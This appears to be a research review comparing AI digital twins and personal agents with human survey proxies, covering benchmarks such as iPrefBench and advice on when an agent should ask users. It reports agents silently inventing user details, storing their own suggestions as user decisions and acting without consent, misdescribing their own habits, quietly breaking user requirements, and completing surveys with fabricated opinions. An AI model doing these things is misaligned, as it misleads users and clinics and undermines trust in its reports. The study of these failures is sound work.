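Digital twins' answers vary less than real people's. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had already found this with ChatGPT in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* ChatGPT's average answers matched survey results, but its answers varied too little. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the twins' answers were too low for people at the top of a scale and too high for people at the bottom.

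Low variation in predictions can be appropriate, because a cautious guess should stay closer to the average than the real answer does. If predictions correlate with real answers at r, the predictions with the smallest squared error have r² times the variance of the real answers. At a correlation of 0.30, that is 9% of the real variance. Low variation matters more when researchers use the predictions to represent a population, or when an agent enters a near-average answer for an unusual user.

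Twins also seem insensitive to changing circumstances. Zhang and Ma used data from a study that followed people through the Covid-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time did not consistently improve their predictions, even though the models usually recognized the dates and events. Such predictions, like a spouse's estimates, can miss how an unusual week changes a person's answers.

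The evidence that AI twins answer too consistently comes from the personality test, where Zhang and Ma measured how strongly each answer was related to other answers about the same trait. The strength of this relationship differed between the twins and people for more than half of the questions, and it was often greater for the twins. Shoppers in Mannheim showed a similar pattern when they rated political parties on behalf of a spouse.

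Wang and colleagues tested whether models relied on demographic type by giving them the wrong person's profile. Each model received eight real answers from one person and the demographic profile of another person chosen at random. If the model relied mainly on the answers, its predictions should still differ between people whose real incomes were high and low, whereas if it relied on the profile, they should differ according to the income listed there.

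When models predicted whether people owned stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts, their predictions depended nearly entirely on the income label. People with household incomes of at least $100,000 were actually 45 percentage points more likely to own these investments than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. When the profiles gave false incomes, the typical model's predictions differed by 51 points between people labeled with those two income levels, but by only 2 points between people who really had them. Across all questions, a statistical model trained on other people's answers also followed the false labels, but it made more use of the person's own answers.

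Language models also make errors that resemble projection. Zhang and Ma's twins were supposed to answer as ordinary people, but when asked how many countries Africa has, three models' twins gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people refuse, five models' twins refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. This may be improving, since one newer model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 reasoning biases found in the human sample, while the others reproduced between five and seven.

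As with human proxies, correcting errors in the average does little to improve predictions of individuals' answers. Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers using real answers from part of the sample. This largely removed the errors in average trait scores but barely changed the item-level correlations.

### Facts, behavior and attitudes

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of facts with attitudes, although they measured differences between groups rather than accuracy for individuals. They divided questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey into those about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, and those about attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality. They counted how many real differences between groups each model reproduced in the right direction. The models had the correct demographic profiles this time. The first two columns cover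 all the differences, and the last two cover only those of at least 20 percentage points.

| Predictions from | Circumstances, all | Attitudes, all | Circumstances, large | Attitudes, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical language model | 76% | 22% | 92% | 34% |
| Statistical model | 92% | 77% | 99% | 94% |

The statistical model had the same information about each person, so the poor results for attitudes do not mean the information was missing. But it had also learned from other people's answers to the same question, which would not be available for a new question.

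On some attitude questions, models got the direction of a difference between groups wrong. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. The main results come from fairly small models, but Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. Even the best models reproduced only about 60% of all the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 82% for the statistical model.

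Human proxies showed no such clear divide in the Illinois telephone interviews. Partners can hear each other's opinions, but a model given only a demographic profile has to rely on what is typical of a group.

Behavior can also be hard for models to predict. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) compared twins' predictions with a survey of people in and around Baltimore. The twins' answers implied that residents walked a few times a week on average, but residents' own answers were closer to a few times a month. The twins also predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had. People can easily answer both questions about themselves, but their income, age and opinions give little indication of whether they had a window open yesterday.

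### Polls made from twins

In many tests, the language model may have read published survey results during training, so it could be recalling answers rather than predicting them. To avoid this, Bafna and colleagues registered their predictions in July 2026, before the new survey began. They built twins of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey by giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The twins then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026.

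The new survey interviewed a fresh sample of 1,161 people, so the researchers could not compare any twin with the person it represented. Instead, they tested whether the twins' answers ranked the questions in the same order as the human answers, for example from the lowest average answer to the highest. A score of 1 in the table means a perfect match. The last column shows how closely two random halves of the human sample agreed, which indicates how reliable the human ranking was.

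| Questions ranked by | Twins | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

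The twins were good enough to help researchers choose questions, the use Bafna and colleagues propose. The rankings are weak evidence of how well the twins predicted individual residents' answers, because the twins could put questions in the right order while mixing up which residents gave which answers. The twins' answers again varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people's answers.

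Accuracy varied by topic in Verasight's later experiments. The third used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about subjects such as health care, education and technology, and the simulated share choosing each answer was off by an average of 14.5 points. The fourth used GPT-5.4 to simulate 1,000 artificial people whom the researchers created from census records, not twins of known individuals. The result was off by 2.1 points for Trump's approval and 12.8 points for awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Increasing the number of artificial people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample repeats the model's mistakes.

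In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls of 14 races typically missed the margin by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls taken on the same day.

Studies disagree about whether models make groups look too similar or too different. Wang and colleagues found that differences between groups were usually too small, and in Verasight's fourth experiment, the predictions for both Democrats and Republicans were closer to an even split than their real answers. But *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center's twins of its own survey panelists exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

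The method of recording answers may explain this. Suppose a model gives every Republican a 60% chance of opposing a policy that 75% of Republicans oppose. Averaging the probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 60% opposition, which is too low. Recording the most likely answer for each person gives 100%. Pew recorded one answer per person, and Wang and colleagues point out that this can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous. An agent filling in a form also has to enter one answer, so it could turn a modest leaning into a definite statement about the user.

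Several organizations involved have a commercial interest in the results. Verasight sells surveys of real people and benefits if twins perform badly. Four of the six researchers behind the retirement study work for the insurer AXA. Market-research firms including Toluna and Qualtrics sell synthetic panels based on survey respondents' data, and the start-up Simile builds twins of real people for companies to question.

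The polling company Gallup is working with Simile on a bank of AI agents. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given in-depth interviews for it since fall 2025. They describe early results for the general population as close enough to justify more research, but give no accuracy figures. Gallup plans to measure how accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the interviews get older, both of which matter for an agent relying on old records. Gallup does not intend to use simulated answers in its published population estimates.

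Verasight's interest is a reason for caution, but its main conclusion has outside support. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Chapekis and colleagues report that Pew's twins also estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults.

### Computers compared with spouses and friends

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used people's Facebook Likes to predict their scores on a personality questionnaire. The computer's predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends. Spouses' ratings were about as accurate as the computer's predictions.

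That result doesn't transfer easily to today's digital twins. The 2015 system was a statistical model trained on many users' Likes and personality scores. The language models that Di Cursi and colleagues tested had to interpret one person's posts without that training, and the posts did not reliably help. A personality score also combines many answers, so random errors partly cancel out and the score should be easier to predict than a single answer on a form.

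None of the 2026 tests described here compared the model with a spouse predicting the same answers. Spouses do better in a rough comparison, since the Illinois couples' answers on attitudes correlated at 0.38 to 0.47 by telephone, while most of Zhang and Ma's item-level correlations were below 0.30. But the Illinois questions covered subjects such as politics, while many of Zhang and Ma's tasks were reasoning puzzles on which a spouse might also do badly.

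A fair comparison between human proxies and AI models would use the same people and the same questions. The study of couples' tastes in dishes, movies and kitchens included partners' predictions, the most popular rating in each age group and people's own second ratings. Researchers could repeat it and add a digital twin built from records that an agent would realistically have.

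## What agents do when a fact about the user is missing

An agent working for a real user can ask the user for a missing fact, unlike a digital twin in a test, which has to answer every question regardless. In tests published in 2026, agents asked too rarely and often completed the task with a detail the user had never given.

### A phone test with two kinds of missing detail

The most direct evidence comes from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Ohio State University and Apple. The researchers gave agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 imitation apps. All the requests came from one invented user, Jordan Avery. The phone's log listed 3,051 past events, such as restaurant bookings, bank transfers and messages.

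Each request left out something the agent needed. For example, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant's name, the time and the number of people. The restaurant is inferable, because the log shows where Jordan usually eats. The time and the number of people are ask-only, because they depend on Jordan's plans for tomorrow.

Human reviewers checked that every missing detail was clearly either inferable or ask-only. If the log contained only weak or mixed evidence of a preference, they edited the log until the preference was clear. Where possible, they made sure the right answer to an ask-only detail differed from the value already in the app, so an agent could not succeed by leaving that value alone. The average task had about two inferable details and 0.9 ask-only details.

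The agents received the whole log. They were instructed to work out what they could from it and to ask about any important detail they could not determine. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, played Jordan and answered only what the agents asked.

Ning and colleagues scored the agents' questions on recall and precision. Recall is the share of ask-only details that an agent asked about. Precision is the share of its requests for information that were necessary, meaning they covered an ask-only detail for the first time. An agent that asks about everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

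| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
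| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The agents could operate the phone well. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a booking, but it got every detail right in fewer than half of the tasks. All seven agents did worse on ask-only details than on inferable ones, and each asked about fewer than half of the ask-only ones.

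Most agents got noticeably more ask-only details right than they asked about. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of them but got 39% right. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, but the large gap suggests that many of its guesses were correct. Someone who checked only the finished booking could not tell a lucky guess from an answer Jordan had given.

When the agents did ask a question, a judge model rated nearly all of their messages as clear and answerable.

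Jordan's tidy records made the test easier than real life. Few people leave records like that, so agents may infer less about real users. The test was also harder in one way, because the researchers had deliberately made many of the default values wrong, whereas defaults in real apps are often right. The simulated user was always available, so asking a question had no downside for the agents.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the results and was one of the agents tested, which could have biased the scores. However, its judgments matched human ones on 95.7% of the scoring criteria in a sample of 100 runs, and results were similar when a Gemini model was the judge. The comparison included no OpenAI models, and newer models may do better than the seven tested.

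### Silent guesses and silent defaults

Ning and colleagues read through all 175 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B failed. The agent had made at least one mistake about what Jordan wanted in 89% of Sonnet's failures and 84% of Qwen's. Difficulty operating the apps explained far fewer failures.

In a common mistake that Ning and colleagues call a silent guess, the agent notices that an ask-only detail is missing but chooses a value without asking. In their example, Jordan wanted a ride "with friends". The agent assumed a group of no more than four and booked a car with one seat too few for the five people going. Qwen's written reasoning often included whether to ask, followed by a justification for guessing.

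In a silent default, the agent never treats the detail as something to decide. When Jordan asked for a round trip for "a few days coming up", an agent booked flights for the dates the app had already filled in.

In one example, Jordan asked an agent to book a table at a nice Japanese restaurant for the following evening. Jordan wanted a table for three at 7:30 but didn't say so. The agent kept the app's party size of two, took the first available time, 7:00, and concluded that the booking matched the request. Ning and colleagues classify this case as a missed inference because the agent also overlooked Jordan's habit of choosing bar seating at such places, but the party size fits their definition of a silent default.

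Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure may prevent some silent guesses, but it is less likely to prevent silent defaults, because the agent has not noticed that a fact is missing.

Agents asked more questions when something visibly blocked them. In the 13 tasks where Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, for example because an item was out of stock, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent got more of the ask-only details right. An empty required box for today's pain on a clinic form might have the same effect, but an agent could easily pass over a box that already contained last month's score.

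Agents also made mistakes with details they could have inferred. When Jordan asked an agent to start recording "my usual morning workout", the agent chose a run, although Jordan had switched from running to cycling over the previous month. Like a proxy relying on a general impression, the agent missed the recent change. Agents chose the right details less often than usual in the ten tasks where Jordan's recent habits differed from older ones.

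### More questions and more history

Ning and colleagues tried two ways to improve the results. In the first, the agent had to read the request and the log before starting, list anything it could not determine from the log, and ask about it.

| | Claude Sonnet 5, usual method | Claude Sonnet 5, questions first | Qwen3.8-27B, usual method | Qwen3.8-27B, questions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully correct | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
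| Inferable details correct | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask-only details correct | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

Both models could identify most of the missing details when they had to look for them first. A separate step for questions made a difference that their general instruction to ask when necessary had not.

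Sonnet's results improved when the questions came first, but it also made many more unnecessary requests. Its percentages work out to about 29 necessary and 19 unnecessary requests over the 130 tasks with the usual method. With the questions first, it made about 96 necessary and 130 unnecessary ones, or about one unnecessary request per task. Qwen went from about 24 necessary and 10 unnecessary requests to about 78 and 50. It found fewer of the missing details than Sonnet but made far fewer unnecessary requests, so an agent can ask more without asking as indiscriminately as Sonnet did.

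The second approach was to vary how much of Jordan's history the agents received. With no history, Qwen got 35% of the inferable details right. The 50 most relevant events raised this to 63%, and the complete log brought no further improvement. The extra history made almost no difference to the ask-only details, which the log did not contain.

With more history, the agents also asked fewer questions, and a larger share of them were necessary. But Qwen's recall, the share of necessary questions that it asked, fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. It had stopped asking some questions that the log could answer, but also some that the log could not. This loosely parallels the couples and roommates who grew more confident as they got to know each other, although this experiment measured the agents' questions rather than their confidence.

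### Conditions the agent has to check

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) found a similar weakness in older models. The researchers created 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, and scattered evidence of these through old conversations and records of browsing and orders. Agents then had to order deliveries, choose local services and book travel for these users.

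Some tasks depended on a condition the agent could not know in advance. For instance, a user might like a restaurant's terrace only when nobody in the group minds the cold. The agent has to remember the preference, realize that it doesn't know who is coming, and find out before booking.

Claude models scored an average of 46.0 out of 100 on ordinary personalized tasks but 27.4 on tasks where a fact about the user was missing. DeepSeek models fell from 44.1 to 27.8, and GLM models from 36.4 to 19.3. Some of the drop may reflect the extra step these tasks require. Agents could also look up some of the missing facts, so the lower scores do not measure only a failure to ask the user.

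Even when the researchers gave the models a correct list of the user's preferences, Claude averaged only 51.2 and DeepSeek 52.7. Agents often picked a popular or highly rated option instead of one that suited the user.

### Stated and unstated assumptions

An agent that does not ask can still tell the user what it has assumed. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compared how 18 models handled 86 everyday requests that could each be met in several reasonable ways. Each model attempted every request three times with a simulated user, and a judge model classified its behavior on 23 points, including how it dealt with missing information.

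Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, although some smaller ones did not. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in the missing information without asking or saying so. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveler who relies on public transport and books accommodation before learning that the agent's plan assumes a car.

The models differed in a similar way when a user's requirements conflicted. GPT and Claude models generally explained the conflict and suggested a workable alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed one of the requirements without making that clear.

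Song and colleagues also asked the models how they usually behave. The models' descriptions matched their most common behavior on only about half of the 23 points. An agent's claim that it always asks about missing details is therefore poor evidence that it does, and watching it on real tasks is better.

The study describes habits rather than accuracy. A stated assumption can still be wrong, but the user can correct it. That works well for advice, which the user reads before acting on it. A form usually has no room for a note such as "assuming you had no alcohol last week", so an agent would have to state the assumption to the user separately before submitting the form.

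An agent can also handle missing information by covering several possibilities. When a parent asked how to automatically limit a child's tablet use, GPT gave instructions for several devices, while Claude asked which device the child had. An agent filling in a form can rarely give more than one answer.

### Training agents not to invent details

Developers can influence how an agent handles a missing fact through the behavior they reward. An earlier version of WebTailBench, a Microsoft test of web agents, penalized an agent for stopping at a page that required customer details, even if it could continue only by making them up. An agent that invented a phone number could therefore have ranked above one that stopped. *Fara-1.5* describes a revised version that counts stopping in that situation as a success.

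The Fara1.5 agents also learned from examples of what to do when details are missing. If the user says only "Please book me a flight", the agent should check which fields the page requires, ask the user for that information and enter it. It should do the same on each new page, then get permission before submitting. If the user has already given a name and email address, the agent should enter those and ask only for the rest. The developers discarded training examples in which the agent went ahead without the approval it needed.

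These examples show how the developers wanted the agents to behave. The published tests do not show how often the agents did so, because nobody was there to answer their questions. Whenever a Fara1.5 agent asked a question, the testing software sent a standard reply telling it to carry on without making anything up. The researchers had removed the option to ask questions from some of the competing agents.

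Web agents may also fill a gap from sources that the user did not offer, as Cheong, Zhang and colleagues report in *GapLeak* (2026).

### A suggestion stored as the user's choice

An agent has no reason to ask the user a question if its memory already seems to contain the answer. But that memory can contain the agent's own suggestions as well as things the user said.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested how agents handle a missing fact about the user by using pairs of almost identical conversations. In one pair, an assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches without checking with the user. The user agrees in one conversation and moves on without responding in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it if the user agreed to the offer and ask the user otherwise.

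Agents received credit only if they handled both cases in a pair correctly, so one that always acted or always asked would score zero. The researchers combined four language models with four memory systems, and the best combinations got 23% of the pairs right. Models given the complete conversations instead of a stored summary scored only between 3% and 14%.

The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models. Of the ignored suggestions that remained in the agents' memories, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. These percentages exclude suggestions the agents did not store, so they don't measure how often an ignored suggestion becomes a false fact. But once a suggestion was in memory, little distinguished it from something the user had decided.

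An assistant that stores its own suggestion as a fact about the user could put a false statement about treatment on a medical form. Suppose it suggests taking lisinopril in the evening, and the user changes the subject. If the assistant stores "takes lisinopril in the evening", it may later enter this on an intake form as though the user had said it. The entry would look like a remembered fact, so neither the assistant nor the clinic would have an obvious reason to check it.

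The agents scored higher when they had a record of what the user had agreed to. When the researchers told a DeepSeek model whether the user had accepted each suggestion, its score rose from 7% to 41%. They also built an add-on that records who proposed something and whether the user agreed, and checks that record before the agent does anything important. With one of the memory systems, the add-on raised a Qwen model's score from 21% to 51% and cut its unauthorized actions from 44% to 8%.

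Real conversations are less clear than these pairs. In a collection of chatbot conversations, users ignored 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3% without saying so. An agent would store many false facts if it treated silence as consent, but would ask many needless questions if it treated every unspoken acceptance as a refusal.

### People who hand questionnaires to AI

Some people who take surveys now get AI to write their answers. The AI is then a survey proxy in the ordinary sense, although the researchers usually don't know they have accepted one.

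In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI use among 250 Americans they paid to complete a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if a respondent copied text from the survey and pasted a passage from elsewhere, pasted text at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI.

On this basis, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of people who took the standard survey through Prolific of using AI, and 83.7% of those who took it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid tasks. Each figure comes from about 50 people. They could not confirm who had used AI, and they counted people who wrote their own answers and had AI tidy the language. The Mechanical Turk figure may also reflect wider problems on that site, since 40.8% of its participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordinated responses.

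Earlier estimates that Xu and Malkin cite also vary. In one online survey, 34% of participants said they had used AI. Another study estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used it for a summarizing task. None of these figures measures how common the practice is in surveys that recruit people at random, where respondents have less reason to rush for the money.

The suspected AI answers differed from the others in content as well as style. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11.1% of the participants suspected of using AI wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6% of the other participants. The suspected answers typically covered four themes, while the others covered one, yet the suspected answers were more similar to each other. The two groups may already have held different opinions, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

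No participant appeared to have used an agent that could complete the survey by itself. Such agents were not widely available in the summer of 2025, so Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. The table shows how often each one completed the survey.

| Survey and request | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard survey, "Fill out the survey for me" | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
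| Standard survey, with the user's general view of new technology | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Standard survey, with an instruction to avoid detection | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey that asked people not to use AI, all three requests | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Survey that blocked copying and pasting, all three requests | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The request "Fill out the survey for me" doesn't include the user's opinions. Perplexity still completed the survey every time and Claude half the time, so they must have made up at least some of the answers. When Claude refused, it explained that surveys usually ask for personal opinions. Gemini refused every time.

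Claude completed the survey more often when the user added one sentence saying they were strongly for or against new technology. It then had to answer detailed questions about drones based on that one general attitude. This dispositional inference could easily make the answers more consistent than the user's real opinions. The completion rates are rough because each request was run only ten times.

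The agents reported that AI had helped in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Perplexity completed seven surveys despite the request not to use AI, and in all seven it chose the option saying that it could not guarantee that it would avoid using AI. A question about AI use can therefore serve the same purpose as the question on a Medicare survey about who filled in the form. It may work less well if users tell their agents to lie, which Xu and Malkin did not test.

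The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US survey researchers, commissioned a report on AI from a task force. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues describe four ways in which respondents might use AI:

- to edit their own answers lightly, much like a spellchecker
- to write answers for them
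- to complete surveys deceptively with automated agents
- to answer through a "digital clone" trained on their own past writing, whether or not they check what it produces

The task force thinks survey researchers can handle some of these uses, such as editing and writing help, by giving clear instructions and asking people to disclose them. Deceptive use also calls for detection methods. The report sets no rule for digital clones, and its opinions are the task force's, not necessarily AAPOR's.

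Rothschild and colleagues are more definite about answers that researchers generate with AI. They say such an answer approximates what a person might say and may at best serve as a proxy, and they want researchers to keep it clearly separate from human answers. The same reasoning applies when a respondent's own agent supplies an opinion the respondent never gave. If the respondent reads and corrects the answer, it is closer to a self-report.

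## When an agent should ask: survey lessons applied

Survey research can help decide when an agent should ask the user instead of answering for them, but only where agents and human proxies are alike. They share some weaknesses, but agents have their own advantages and problems.

### How far agents resemble proxies

Neither a proxy nor an agent can remember the target's experiences or feel their pain. *Unraveling honest responding*, a review of ways to get people to answer honestly rather than to look good, confirms that proxies often struggle with emotions, attitudes and other internal states. An agent usually has even less to go on than a spouse, who may notice visible signs of pain such as a limp.

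Proxy respondents and AI agents can both fill a gap from a general picture of the person. Monteiro and colleagues built an experimental tool that drew conclusions from 18 people's ChatGPT conversations and showed them the results. The tool treated one participant's single request as a lasting habit. Another participant had brainstormed for an acting class for business students, and the tool listed acting as an interest. Spouses guess in a similar way, but from years of evidence rather than one chat. ChatGPT itself may not draw the same conclusions as the tool.

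An agent has less excuse for guessing than a proxy respondent does, because it can usually ask the user. If the user is asleep or in surgery when the form is due, the agent's position is closer to the proxy's.

Couples agree closely about activities they share, but this is no reason to trust an agent on the same topics, because agents don't share the user's activities as spouses do. Agents may hold exact logs, however, so couples' poor agreement on counts doesn't justify distrusting an agent that has a complete log.

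A good record can be more reliable than the user. The benefit recipients in Moore's study left out many payments that were in the files. *What leads to measurement errors* links answers from three surveys to government records and confirms that such errors are large. But records have gaps too. *Automatic Tax Filing* simulated pre-filled US tax returns for 2019 and found that the government's existing records could accurately complete only 42% to 48% of them. Accuracy was lower for people with higher incomes, and higher for people who were unmarried or had fewer dependents. An agent that relies on records will probably do best for people with simple affairs, who need the least help.

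Finally, a model that misreads a question on a form may misread it for every user, whereas a thousand wives will make a variety of mistakes about their husbands' medicines. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) describes a similar problem in a German panel survey, where a data-processing error led interviewers to put the same false statement about welfare benefits to 393 households. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so a clinic that receives thousands of forms from one model could get a badly distorted picture of its patients. But a developer who finds the error can correct it for everyone at once.

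### The four fields on the intake form

The table applies these points to the clinic form. The last column gives a survey finding that supports each choice.

| Field | What the agent should do | If it cannot reach the user | Survey finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Look it up | Enter it | Proxies reported height much as people did themselves |
| Current medicines | Look them up and ask the user to check the list | Enter the list with its source and date | Relatives knew whether farmers used pesticides but were less sure which |
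| Drinks last week | Ask | Leave it blank | Students made their partners' weeks look too similar |
| Pain today | Ask | Leave it blank | Caregivers' pain scores matched patients' only moderately |

Inference alone is not the best choice for any of these fields, but it would suit a less important one, such as preferred pharmacy, which the agent could infer from where the user usually collects prescriptions.

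A date of birth never changes, and official records nearly always contain it. *A procedure to correct proxy-reported weight in the National Health Interview Survey* shows how much easier it is for proxies to report stable facts. Height did not differ between proxy reports and self-reports. But body mass index, which depends on height and weight, averaged 25.3 in proxy reports and 26.0 in self-reports in 1996, so the difference must have come from weight. Some of that difference may be due to selection, if the people with proxies really were lighter.

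An agent needs to get the details of a user's medicines right. *The upper midwest health study* cites research in which proxies agreed very closely with the original respondents on whether someone had ever used pesticides, but only 50% to 75% of the time on specific products. A wife may likewise know that her husband takes something for his blood pressure without knowing the drug or dose. A pharmacy record gives those details, and the user can add what it leaves out, such as a painkiller bought without a prescription. If the user remembers 10 mg and the record lists 20 mg, the agent should point out the conflict instead of silently choosing one.

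An agent that estimates last week's drinks from the user's habits could be far off. Even a spouse can find some habits hard to report. *Agreement between Myocardial Infarction Patients and Their Spouses on Reporting of Data*, which covers 82 possible risk factors for heart disease, found that patients and spouses gave similar reports on most of the traditional ones but might differ on leisure-time physical inactivity.

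The clearest case for asking the user is a question about their pain today, and the agent should leave the answer blank if nobody can ask them. Canada's health survey likewise left its most subjective questions blank when a proxy had to answer. Human proxies don't often choose to leave answers blank. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares 33 pairs of interviews. Questions about medical history and family medical history went unanswered most often, but only about 4% of their answers were missing or unknown.

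Leaving an answer blank is useful only if the clinic doesn't read the blank as "no". The heart study faced this problem when people answered "don't know" about a disease, so it calculated the results twice, once counting those people as not having the disease and once treating the answer as missing. An agent that finds no record of an allergy and enters "none" is treating missing information as a "no" without telling anyone.

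### Weighing an error against a question

These choices also depend on how much harm an error would do. A simple rule is to ask when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of asking.

Suppose an agent's inferred "no" is wrong 14.5% of the time, the rate for proxies in the earlier validation example, and answering a question takes the user half a minute. If an error would take up 30 minutes of the user's time, perhaps because the clinic has to rearrange the appointment, the user loses an average of 0.145 × 30, or 4.35 minutes, when the agent enters "no" without asking, so the agent should ask. If the receptionist could fix the error in two minutes, the average loss is 0.29 minutes and the agent should not ask. The two options break even when an error takes up about 3.4 minutes.

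The rule comes from decision theory, which recommends the option with the best average outcome. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to software assistants in 1999. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft system that read an email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if not. With p as the probability that the user wants it,

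expected value = p × value if wanted + (1 − p) × value if not wanted.

The values below are invented, with 1 as the best outcome.

| Option | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Create the appointment | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, doing nothing is best when p is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 89%, and acting is best above that. These thresholds shift with the situation because an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry.

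Horvitz wrote about uncertainty over what the user wants, but an agent filling in a form is often unsure of a fact. The same reasoning applies, except that the agent can't always do nothing, because some fields are compulsory. Horvitz also recommended doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Similarly, an agent that knows the drug but not the dose can enter "lisinopril, dose unknown".

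The simple rule assumes that the user will give the right answer. If the user might also be wrong, the benefit of asking is

(agent's chance of error − user's chance of error) × cost of an error.

In the 30-minute example, asking is still worthwhile if the user would be wrong 5% of the time, because it saves 0.095 × 30, or 2.85 minutes. When the agent can read a benefit payment in an official file, the user may be more likely than the agent to get it wrong, and replacing the record with the user's answer would then do harm on average.

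The rule also gives a rough idea of whether agents should ask more than they do now. When Ning and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 5 ask its questions first, it made about 178 more requests for information and got roughly 47 more ask-only details right. At half a minute each, the extra requests would take 89 minutes of the user's time, or about 1.9 minutes for each error avoided. They were therefore worthwhile if avoiding an error would justify spending about two minutes of the user's time. Combining several questions in one message could reduce the time each one takes.

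### Why an overall error rate is not enough

An agent can apply the rule only if it knows how often it is wrong about that type of question. For example, averaging the Iowa spouses' results for hospital stays and doctor visits would give a misleading figure for both.

The error rate can also depend on the answer. In the earlier blood thinner example, the agent was wrong about 8.5% of users overall, but 9 of its 21 "yes" answers were wrong (43%), compared with 8 of its 179 "no" answers (4.5%). Suppose asking the user takes half a minute and correcting a wrong "yes" takes a five-minute phone call. Using the overall rate, the expected loss from not asking is 0.43 minutes, so the agent would not ask. Using the correct rate for a "yes", 43%, the expected loss is 2.1 minutes, so it should ask. It should also ask before answering "no", even though only 4.5% of those answers are wrong, because a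 surgeon who doesn't know about a blood thinner could put the patient's life at risk.

The agent needs the error rate among users for whom it would give the same answer, not the 40% underreport rate in that example, because it doesn't know whether this user takes the drug.

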